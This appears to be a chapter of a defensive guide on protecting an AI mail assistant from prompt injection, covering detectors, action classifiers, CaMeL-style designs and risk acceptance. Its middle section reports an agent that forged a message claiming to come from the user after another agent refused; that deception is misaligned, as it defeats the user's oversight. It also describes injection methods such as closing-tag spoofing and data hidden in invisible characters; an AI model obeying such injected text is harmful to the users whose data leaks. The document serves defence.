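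Extended thinking sometimes makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it also makes a model slower and more expensive to run. In computer-use tests that Anthropic published in September, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on 0.18% of attempts with thinking and 3.57% without. These figures replace the July ones because Gray Swan had mislabelled earlier "without thinking" results for this generation of models. In the browser test of Opus 4.8, however, attacks succeeded more often with thinking (31.5%) than without (17.8%), so the team has to test the setting it plans to use.

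### Marking outside content

The assistant's software can put a tag before and after each email and tell the model that everything between the tags is information to process, never an instruction. David C says that even simple XML tags can help, and that Microsoft found other ways of marking data that make injection harder. Marking adds only a few tokens, and it raises no false alarms because the software treats every outside message alike.

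An attacker can type a closing tag in the middle of the invoice so that the rest appears to come from the developer. The software should remove such tags from incoming mail or use a different random tag for each message. Ordinary code can guarantee that the tags are in the right place, but the model may still follow instructions written between them.

Researchers have also tried putting the mark inside the model. Instructional Segment Embedding labels text as system instructions, user instructions, data or output. Red Hat says this improves results by a modest 15% to 18%. It prefers ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, because the application decides which text is data. Both methods require extra training, so a company that rents a commercial model can't add them itself.

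### Detectors on incoming content

A detector checks each email, attachment or web page for signs of an injected instruction. Many products use a separate language model for this, often called a guardrail. Red Hat points out that a small, fast guardrail may miss an instruction hidden in a puzzle or a role-play, even though the larger main model can understand and follow it. But a guardrail as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

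Anthropic uses probes, which are lightweight detectors trained on the main model's internal representations of the text. With a probe, a second large model doesn't have to reread the text. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when a probe in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, flags a web page, the software adds a warning and still passes the page to the model. A detected attack can therefore still succeed if the model ignores the warning.

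Adding a detector may help little unless it is a good one. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's original safeguards cut the attack success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, whereas improved ones cut it to 1.4%. Anthropic still called a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk. Detectors also become less effective as attackers find new disguises. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk, describes using automated attackers to find a detector's mistakes, then retraining the detector on those mistakes. The developers release a new version only if it still catches enough attacks and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

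False alarms are a serious problem for the mail assistant because nearly all of its mail is harmless. If it receives 50,000 outside messages a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces 500 false alarms daily. If one message in 100,000 contains a competent attack, that is about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

A list of forbidden phrases is the crudest kind of detector. Attackers can get past it with new wording, another language or invisible characters, and it also blocks legitimate mail, such as a customer's request to "ignore my previous instructions and ship to the old address". It can catch copies of an attack already circulating, but the team shouldn't count it as a layer of defense.

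### Classifiers on outgoing actions

A classifier can check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Claude Code's auto mode combines such a classifier with a probe that checks incoming content. The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, or the documents the agent has read, which might contain an attack.

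In the mail assistant, such a classifier would receive the employee's request, "summarise today's mail", and a command to send a spreadsheet to an unknown address. It could block the command without receiving the invoice, because the employee didn't ask to send anything. But if the employee writes "reply to the supplier", the classifier can't check without the mail whether the address belongs to the supplier or came from an attacker.

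To limit delay, auto mode first applies a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, in which the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both the filter alone and the full process:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick filter alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
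| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. If the staff's assistants attempted 10,000 actions a day, the filter alone would wrongly block about 850 and the full process about 40. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, in which an agent exceeded its user's wishes without any attacker. The data-theft figure comes from attempts that are closer to prompt injection, but Anthropic generated them artificially. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A request to the mail assistant such as "Deal with this invoice" could cause the same error.

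Another weakness is that the classifier doesn't check everything the agent does. In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because of unchecked file edits. An action classifier also can't help when the harm is in the assistant's answer, such as a summary that leaves out an urgent warning.

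The classifier also needs a trustworthy record of what the user asked for. In one rare case during internal use, an agent running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model asked a second agent to post a code review, and the second agent refused to act without an order from the user. The first agent then started another agent with a message that falsely claimed to come from the user. Auto mode blocked the command. An assistant that passes work between agents should use ordinary code to label the employee's words, so that no agent can forge them.

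People approve requests too readily, although many teams would rather rely on a person's approval. Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and an employee may judge an email's recipient more easily than a programmer judges a command. Still, the mail assistant's team shouldn't assume that its approval step will stop most attacks.

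### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 emails that would all fool the unprotected assistant. A detector stops 90% of them and lets 100 through. The action classifier also stops 90% of such attacks when tested alone. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's, it stops 90 of the remaining 100, and ten attacks succeed, or 1%. If both layers miss exactly the same emails, the classifier stops none of the 100, and 10% succeed. The general rule is:

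P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the detector has missed)

A vendor's miss rate for the classifier alone doesn't show how often the classifier misses attacks that have already got past the detector. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks succeed. If the classifier instead misses half of the attacks that get past the detector, 5% succeed.

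Two detectors on incoming text are likely to make the same mistakes. They process the same words and have probably learned from similar examples, so an invoice that sounds like a colleague's request may fool both. An action classifier that never receives the invoice can't be misled directly by its wording. To get past both a text detector and an action classifier, the attacker must write text that doesn't look like an attack and also make the agent propose an action that seems to match what the employee wanted.

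Anthropic says it designed the two layers to fail independently, but attackers can look for weaknesses the layers share. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to answer suppliers' questions, an invoice that politely requests last year's price list may look harmless to the detector, and the reply may look authorised to the classifier. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the security researcher Rehberger attacked Opus 5 in auto mode through individually reasonable steps and succeeded in three or four of five runs per configuration, although a commissioned test of 72 scenarios had recorded no successes.

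By the same rule, a tired reviewer adds little protection. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous actions and a tired reviewer independently misses 86.4% of those, about 9.5% of all dangerous actions still get through.

### Opus 4.8 with and without safeguards

The July system card for Opus 5 also gives results for Opus 4.8, which show how much the benefit of added layers varies. Anthropic tested the full auto mode in the browser but only the probes in coding and computer use. These are the figures with extended thinking:

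| Setting | Added layers | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Probes and action classifier | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Coding | Probes | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | Probes | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |

In the browser, the number of successful attempts fell from about 406 to one. The probes stopped about 70% of the successful attacks in coding but only 28% in computer use. The action classifier may not explain all of the difference, because the tests also differed in other ways. People developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks weren't designed to get past auto mode. In computer use, the automated attacker worked directly on the test scenarios.

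An earlier result also suggests that the classifier accounts for only part of the reduction in successful attacks. In May, Anthropic reported that its safeguards at the time had already cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, or about six successes, although the software around the model may have differed. Auto mode lets through about one in 400 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Two independent layers that each stop 95% of attacks would produce that result, but so would one excellent layer and one that adds almost nothing. Anthropic would have to publish results for each layer alone to show which explanation is right.

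The rise from seven to eight broken scenarios in computer use could easily be chance. In one scenario, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts without the probes and succeeded once in 200 attempts with them. But the probes clearly did not remove the weak scenarios. If an attack works 20% of the time and a detector stops 70% of the successes, 6% of attempts still succeed, and an attacker with 200 attempts is almost certain to get through.

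Gray Swan showed this limit in September with a stronger version of its automated attacker, trained for longer and on the same 40 coding scenarios it would later face. Against Opus 5, it succeeded on 90.93% of attempts without probes and 18.21% with them, and it succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios either way. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that gives the attacker unrealistic advantages. The probes helped much less with Sonnet 5, cutting the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%. Perhaps the attacks that work on Sonnet 5 look less like injections, so the probes miss them too. Whatever the reason, a team can't assume that a detector will work as well with one model as it does with another.

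Safeguards can interfere with each other. Anthropic's newer models have a separate classifier that checks for requests to help with hacking and sends suspicious ones to Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to hijack. In the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1, and 9.26% of attack attempts succeeded. None succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. Switching models did no measurable harm on Gray Swan's broader benchmark, and Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. A team should find out which model answers when a safeguard intervenes.

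### Choosing layers for the mail assistant

The team can add and test the layers in this order:

1. Choose a model by its results without added safeguards, in a setting close to email and with the thinking mode the team will use. Measure the assistant's own success rate before adding anything.
2. Mark everything that an outsider can write, including subject lines, sender names, attachments and calendar invitations. Check in code that nobody can close the tags early.
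3. Run a detector on ordinary mail for two weeks without letting it intervene, and count the false alarms. Then decide what a flag should do. A warning to the model does little harm if it is wrong, so the detector can be quite sensitive. If a flag keeps a message from the assistant, the threshold should be higher, and the employee should still be able to open the message.
4. Put a classifier on sending, forwarding, sharing and deleting. Supply the employee's request, the proposed action and a list of the company's own domains, but withhold the incoming mail. Searches within the mailbox can skip this check to save time.
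5. Limit retries. Claude Code returns a refusal to the agent so that it can try a safer method, and stops for a human after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. The mail assistant could stop sooner, since a refused email rarely needs several more attempts.
6. Test the same attacks with no added layers, with the detector alone, with the classifier alone and with both.

The last step is to measure whether the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose 300 attacks fool the unprotected assistant, the detector alone lets 60 of them through, and the classifier alone lets 30 through. If the layers failed independently, about 6 would get past both. If 20 do, the layers share a weakness, and the team should read those 20 emails before adding a third layer. The team should also have someone design attacks against the complete system, because attacks that weren't designed to beat the classifier will make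 it look more effective than it is.

Each layer should stop enough attacks to justify how much it disrupts legitimate work. To measure the disruption, the team can give the assistant a few hundred ordinary tasks with and without each layer, and record how many it completes and how long they take. If a second detector catches two more attacks but causes the assistant to fail one task in 20, tuning the first detector is probably better than adding the second.

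### Questioning a vendor who claims to "stop" prompt injection

David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection, and to look for vendors who understand how their product reduces it. Some vendors agree. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mick McNeil, who runs that agent company, as saying that "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection".

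If a vendor tells the mail assistant's team that its filter stops 99% of attacks, the team should ask whether that is a percentage of attempts or of scenarios, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the attacker could study the filter and adapt. Repeated attempts can defeat added safeguards too. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a screen with Anthropic's safeguards on, the attack success rate still reached 57.1% within 200 attempts.

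The buyer should then ask for results without the filter, on the same model and kind of work. If the model already resists 98% of the attacks in the test, a filter that raises this to 99% stops only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The vendor should also be able to say how many harmless messages the filter flags, how much delay it adds, which content it can't inspect, and whether it blocks flagged messages or only adds a warning.

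A trial is better evidence than any of these answers. The team can run the filter on its own mail and have its testers attack it, with permission to publish the results. A vendor who can't supply a false-alarm rate or won't allow the trial has given the team no reason to relax any other control.

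## Limiting the damage when an attack succeeds

Training, detectors and classifiers all let some attacks through, so the mail assistant's team also has to limit what a hijacked assistant can do. The team should enforce these limits in ordinary code, so that they hold even when the model obeys an attacker. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the strict standard that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

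### Listing what the assistant can read, change and send

The team starts by listing the assistant's permissions. For each one, it writes down the worst thing an attacker could do with it and looks for a narrower version that still lets the assistant do its job.

| Permission | Worst use | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Open any file the employee can open | Find the salary spreadsheet | Open only files the employee picks |
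| Email any address | Send the spreadsheet to a stranger | Email only addresses the employee supplies |
| Delete messages | Destroy a warning about a deadline | Move messages to a recoverable folder |
| Edit the calendar | Invite an outsider and put private data in the invitation | Create entries without guests |
| Display links and images | Leak data through a web address | Display plain text |

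Data can leave through the calendar, because an invitation sends text to every guest, and a team could easily miss this. Data can also leave through a comment on a document shared with another company.

Next, the team traces each route from a stranger's text to a harmful permission, as it did for the invoice during triage. It can remove the permission, narrow it, or give it to a separate component that never receives the stranger's text. Any of these changes can stop the salary theft.

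Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning a program gets only the access its task needs. A list of permitted tools is usually too coarse for agents. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, who said that such lists had made some attacks easier because the agent already had approval for the commands the attacker needed. A list that permits "send email" also permits the salary theft, so the rule has to restrict the recipient and the attachment too.

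Tight rules can make an agent complete fewer tasks and use more model calls. Progent checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of privilege rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports three runs of a test with a small open model, in which Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get past Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though the attack may have been weak. While under attack, the agent completed 27.1% of its users' tasks with Progent and 45.2% without it. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task with Progent. Many of those calls were used to write and update the rules, and a team with a single mail assistant could avoid them by writing fixed rules.

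### Rules for spotting dangerous combinations

David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While reading a stranger's invoice, the assistant could then do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't open the employee's files.

This rule works badly when the employee says, "Reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting." The sender has no right to search the employee's files, so the assistant loses that right as soon as it reads the email, and it can't answer. The employee wanted the email to determine which question the assistant answers, but not which files it opens or where it sends them.

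*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) refines the idea by letting only one source supply each field of an action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named software repository. The PDFs may supply the text of the report, but only the user may supply the repository's name. If hidden text in a PDF names the attacker's repository, the checking software finds no match in the user's request and blocks the action.

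Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive actions from existing tests, and the checker wrongly approved none of them. When they merged all sources into a single trusted category, it approved 94% of the actions it should have refused. They have not yet measured attacks on a running agent from start to finish or tested attackers who adapt.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three, and removing any one of them prevents an outsider from stealing data. But it does not necessarily prevent other kinds of damage. An assistant that can read outside mail and delete messages, but not send any, lacks the third element, yet an attacker could still make it delete an urgent warning.

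Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, without human supervision or another reliable check, an agent may have at most two of three properties in a session: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. In Meta's example, an email agent could follow the rule by reading only mail from trusted senders, working without private data, or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

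The recruiter's CV screener complies with the Rule of Two because it reads untrusted CVs and personal data but only returns a score. A candidate can still win an interview by hiding a line of text in their CV. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes as a less serious consequence, but a wrong score is the main harm for the recruiter.

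The rule also applies to one session at a time. If the assistant saves a note from an invoice today and reads it tomorrow in a session that can send mail, the attacker's text enters the second session. The team should label stored notes from outside mail as untrusted. Fogel calls the trifecta and the Rule of Two "helpful heuristics" and says that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

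### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a more thorough design, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how it works. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to find a supplier's address in the latest email and send the supplier a delivery schedule.

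1. **Planning.** A privileged model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

```
email = latest_email()
address = ask_reader("Find the supplier's address", email)
schedule = open_file("delivery schedule")
send_email(to=address, attachment=schedule)
```

2. **Execution.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never receives the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.
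3. **Reading.** The interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns an address, and the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
4. **Labelling.** The interpreter attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes what they record: the sources a value came from and the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels, so the supplier's address carries the label of the outside email.
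5. **Checking.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small Python function. The policy for sending mail could require a trusted recipient who may also read the attachment. The address came from an outside email, so unless it matches a known contact, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

The labels close a gap in the original dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Separating the two models stops an attacker from adding steps, but a malicious email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program would then run as planned and send the schedule to the attacker.

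### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such agents, the guarantee is that changing data labelled as untrusted cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. An attacker therefore cannot make a new address count as trusted by rewording the invoice.

The guarantee depends on labelling the right things. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that CaMeL-style labels protect one example plan no matter how the quarantined model behaves. It also shows that labels that track data but ignore decisions do not protect every plan. Suppose a plan sends a report to Alice if an email is urgent and to Bob otherwise. Both addresses came from the employee and count as trusted, but the stranger who wrote the email chooses between them. CaMeL's strict mode also labels such decisions, but the proof does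 not cover that mode.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an undefended agent. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, no attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defences against attacks that adapted to them. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence.

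The loss can be far greater. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan after discovering something. They built 60 tasks that all require this, for example by having the agent follow a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Without a defence, the three commercial models in their main comparison completed between 52% and 60% of these tasks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the models completed none of the tasks.

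Researchers disagree about which benchmark better represents a mail assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of such an assistant's actions should depend on untrusted data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives an everyday counterexample, in which a user asks the assistant to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. A CaMeL plan could include that choice, but then any stranger could cause the assistant to create an entry. The team can estimate how much functionality it would lose by counting how many of a few hundred real requests a plan written in advance could not handle.

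CaMeL also leaves several problems open. It does not try to stop a malicious document from producing a misleading summary. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats that text as trusted. Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated ways to leak information without sending it directly. For example, a program might stop with an error only when a private figure exceeds some limit. An outsider who notices that an expected message never arrived can then learn something about the figure.

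### Simpler patterns and newer designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that a developer can choose between or combine. CaMeL is an example of "code then execute".

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never receives their results | Nothing through outside data |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
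| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside data, and the planner handles the results without reading them | Change those results |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Change values, unless a policy blocks them |
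| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

Separating the models doesn't protect data that the quarantined model already has. Suppose the quarantined model drafts a reply to a supplier and also receives the employee's recent mail. A malicious message could make the model hide private details in the draft as invisible characters. The planner never has to read the draft, and the employee may not notice anything wrong. When drafting the reply, the quarantined model should therefore receive only what the supplier is allowed to know.

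*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to recover tasks that agents cannot complete under CaMeL. It lets an agent change its plan during a task but checks where sensitive values came from. Before the task starts, a model that receives only trusted information sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule may allow values from the user's request, from a sender the user named, or from the user's own protected records. If an employee asks the assistant to follow the instructions in Alice's email, the software accepts values from mail that the platform has verified as Alice's and rejects values from a stranger who signs as Alice.

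On AgentDyn, a GPT-4o-mini agent with ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks when not under attack, compared with 46.7% without a defence. ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. These results come from ROPE's developers, but they suggest that a defence can preserve much more of an agent's usefulness than CaMeL's score of zero implies. But ROPE gives up the fixed plan, so an attacker may still influence which steps the agent takes, provided every sensitive value passes ROPE's check. ROPE also can't help if someone has taken over Alice's account.

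Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given spot on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program, with alternatives for many possible screens, before it received any screenshot. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a computer-use benchmark.

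An attacker could not add steps to these programs but could put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent would click the notice because its plan included closing them. Foerster and colleagues cross-checked the screen in several ways, which reduced this risk but did not eliminate it. The mail assistant's team should therefore give it specific functions for reading and sending mail instead of letting it operate a mail program on screen.

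### Whether narrow tasks close the flaw

For some narrow tasks, these designs close the flaw. Suppose an assistant sorts incoming mail into five folders. A model reads one message at a time and can return only a number from one to five, and ordinary code then moves the message. However an attacker words a malicious email, it can affect only which folder that email goes into. A tester can check all five outputs without using a model. If every folder is harmless and the code is correct, prompt injection poses no remaining security risk.

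David C's claim that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated therefore needs a qualification. The mail sorter's model is as easy to confuse as before, but the system is secure because every output an attacker could choose is acceptable. The CV screener doesn't meet this condition even if it can answer only yes or no, because a wrong "yes" is itself harmful. Map-reduce would stop one candidate's CV from changing the model's judgement of another, but a dishonest candidate could still take someone else's place.

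General assistants rarely meet the condition, since they produce free text and employees want them to handle unforeseen requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. More specific requests help. In Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and no more than 64% of the time when the user named the action.

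### Human confirmation

Many of these designs ask a person to decide when the software can't. A careful employee would stop the salary spreadsheet from going to a stranger, but people who see too many requests stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved nearly all requests. Willison mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* notes that Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans, so a classifier now makes many decisions users used to make.

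The mail assistant should request approval rarely enough that people still read the requests. If 1,000 employees' assistants send 10,000 emails a day and every email needs approval, each employee makes an average of ten decisions a day. Requiring approval only for emails to new addresses, if those are one in 20, would reduce that to one decision every two days. These volumes are invented, but the team can count its own before choosing a rule.

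Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against exempting all internal mail, because an attacker could make the assistant ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. A better exemption covers only internal messages that contain no text derived from outside mail. The software can identify these messages if it labels its data.

Ordinary code should write the confirmation request and show the full address, where the address came from, whether the employee has written to it before, and the attached files. The request should leave out the model's explanation, which the attacker may have influenced. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that checking a draft is much easier on a desktop screen than by voice, so a voice assistant should save drafts for later review.

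### Lockdown Mode

Vendors can also offer a restricted mode for people with sensitive data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes one and says that most users don't need it. Willison's *OpenAI Help* (2026) reports that OpenAI first mentioned the mode in February 2026 and had begun offering it to personal accounts by June.

Lockdown Mode blocks most of the ways ChatGPT could leak data. Browsing uses only cached pages, so no live request can carry a secret to an attacker's server. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page adds that the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, limits image display, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis. Because software disables these features, a hijacked model can't turn them back on.

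Lockdown Mode does not stop a malicious file from influencing ChatGPT's answers. Data could still leave through connected apps, which administrators control in company accounts. OpenAI advises them to let an app write data only if they are sure that nobody untrusted can see the result. An app that adds comments to documents shared with suppliers would fail this test. Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

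Users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and an attacker could use an injected answer to encourage them to do so. The mode removes many of the actions an assistant can take, so it suits an employee who wants to ask questions about confidential files more than someone who needs the assistant to act on their behalf.

### The mail assistant redesigned

The mail assistant's team could combine these ideas as follows:

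1. A planning model receives only the employee's request. Ordinary code holds the passwords and access keys and makes every tool call.
2. A separate model without tools reads each outside message on its own. It can return a value of a fixed type, such as a date, or a summary that goes only to the employee's screen, in plain text.
3. The code accepts a recipient only if the employee chose the address in this request. For replies, it also accepts the verified sender of the message that the employee selected.
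4. The assistant can open only files that the employee picked for the task. The code also checks whether the recipient may receive each file, and never sends salary files outside the company.
5. The model that drafts an outside reply receives only the message and the chosen files. The code removes invisible characters, and the employee approves the draft.
6. Deleted messages go to a recoverable folder. The code lists every new message beside the summaries, so a summary can't hide one.

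If the code and labels are correct, the malicious invoice can no longer make the assistant open the salary spreadsheet or send it to anyone, even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions. It also can't make the assistant leak data through an image, write to colleagues in the employee's name or permanently delete a message. These attacks are impossible in the same sense that the SQL injection attack on the bank became impossible after its developer fixed the query.

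An attacker can still use the invoice to produce a false summary or insert a misleading sentence into a draft. The invoice could also state the wrong bank details or lead the employee to attach the wrong file. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox will pass the sender check.

The redesign also changes what employees can ask for:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| "Summarise today's mail" | Works, without links or images |
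| "Send this schedule to Bob" | Works if the employee confirms which Bob |
| "Add meeting requests to my calendar" | Creates tentative entries without guests |
| "Reply with the information the sender wants" | The employee has to pick the files and approve the draft |
| "Deal with this invoice" | Lost, because the invoice would determine the actions |
| "Open the link and fill in the form" | Lost |
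| "Answer suppliers while I'm away" | Lost, because nobody is there to approve the replies |

The team can recover some of the lost tasks by building separate, narrower assistants. For example, an assistant that answers suppliers overnight could read their questions and a public price list, and reply only to the verified sender. Without access to the employee's mailbox or files, a hijacked assistant could mislead a supplier but not reveal anything private. A company that can't rebuild a commercial assistant can still put a checking layer between the assistant and its tools, if the vendor allows it. Progent and a similar system called FORGE work without changes to the agent, according to their developers. Such a layer can block a forbidden recipient or attachment, but it can't determine where the model got an address unless something else tracks the data.

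## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

The redesigned mail assistant still leaves some risk, and a company that can't redesign its assistant is left with more. Either way, someone has to decide whether to run the assistant.

### Accept, mitigate, transfer or avoid

Souppaya and Scarfone describe four ways to respond to the risk from a software vulnerability. Companies can combine them, and most would for a mail assistant.

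| Response | Meaning in the NIST guide | For the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | Leave the software as it is, because existing controls should prevent exploitation or the impact would be low | Keep the summaries, knowing that some may be false |
| **Mitigate** | Remove the vulnerability or add controls that make it harder to exploit | Require approval for mail to outside addresses |
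| **Transfer** | Share the consequences with another party | Buy insurance against data theft |
| **Avoid** | Remove what the attacker could reach | Switch off sending, or the whole assistant |

An organisation accepts the risk of its software by using it. A company that switched on the mail assistant without discussing prompt injection has accepted that risk without deciding to or knowing how large it is.

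Transferring the risk works less well here than for conventional software. The guide's examples include moving to a hosted service so that the provider handles patching. The provider of a hosted mail assistant can repair a faulty link filter for every customer at once, but it has no patch for the model's tendency to follow injected instructions. Insurance can pay for some of the loss if the policy covers this kind of attack, but it can't make leaked salaries private again.

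Souppaya and Scarfone also want organisations to verify and monitor every response, including those that don't involve a patch. For the mail assistant, that means checking that the approval step still works, that the insurance hasn't lapsed and that nobody has switched sending back on.

### An acceptance record with no closing date

When a bank postpones a patch, the exception ends once staff install it. Nothing comparable will end the acceptance of prompt injection, so the record has to include its own end date and the events that would end it sooner. A record for the mail assistant might look like this, with invented values:

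| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Owner** | The head of operations, who pays for the assistant and can switch it off |
| **Scope** | Version 4.2, used by 1,000 staff to read outside mail and draft replies |
| **Measured rate** | Files left the company in 2 of 300 test scenarios with the approval step on, and in 12 with it off |
| **Worst case** | An outsider obtains every customer contract that one employee can open |
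| **Conditions** | Outside mail needs approval, and the assistant has no access to salary files |
| **Expiry** | 31 May 2027 |
| **Reopened by** | A new model, tool or source of outside text; a failed condition; a confirmed theft; a published way around the approval step |

The risk owner should be someone who benefits from the assistant and will be accountable for a loss. A security engineer can measure the risk, but usually can't decide whether faster replies are worth it. David C says that the people who own the risk need to understand that it will remain.

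The record lists the worst case separately because a low success rate doesn't limit the harm a single theft could do. The conditions for acceptance should be settings that software can check. If one fails, the acceptance should lapse, and the assistant should stop sending mail until the owner decides again.

At the expiry date, the owner should receive new test results and either sign again or let the permission end. Six months is a reasonable maximum term, since the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. An entry that reads only "residual risk low, accepted" is almost useless, because no later event could show that it was wrong.

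### The expected loss from the mail assistant

To compare controls, the team can estimate what the remaining risk costs. Suppose the company faces 20 attack campaigns a year, each has a 2% chance of success, and a successful one costs $500,000. The 2% applies to a whole campaign, meaning everything one attacker does against the company, which may include hundreds of emails.

With 20 campaigns a year and a 2% chance that each succeeds, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 a year. At a loss of $500,000 per success, the expected annual loss is 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000. If the campaigns are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

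The company could add a detector that halves the success rate of attacks, or narrow the assistant's permissions so that a successful attack costs only $10,000.

| | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0.4 | 33% | $200,000 |
| **Success rate halved** | 0.2 | 18% | $100,000 |
| **Loss per success cut to $10,000** | 0.4 | 33% | $4,000 |
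| **Both** | 0.2 | 18% | $2,000 |

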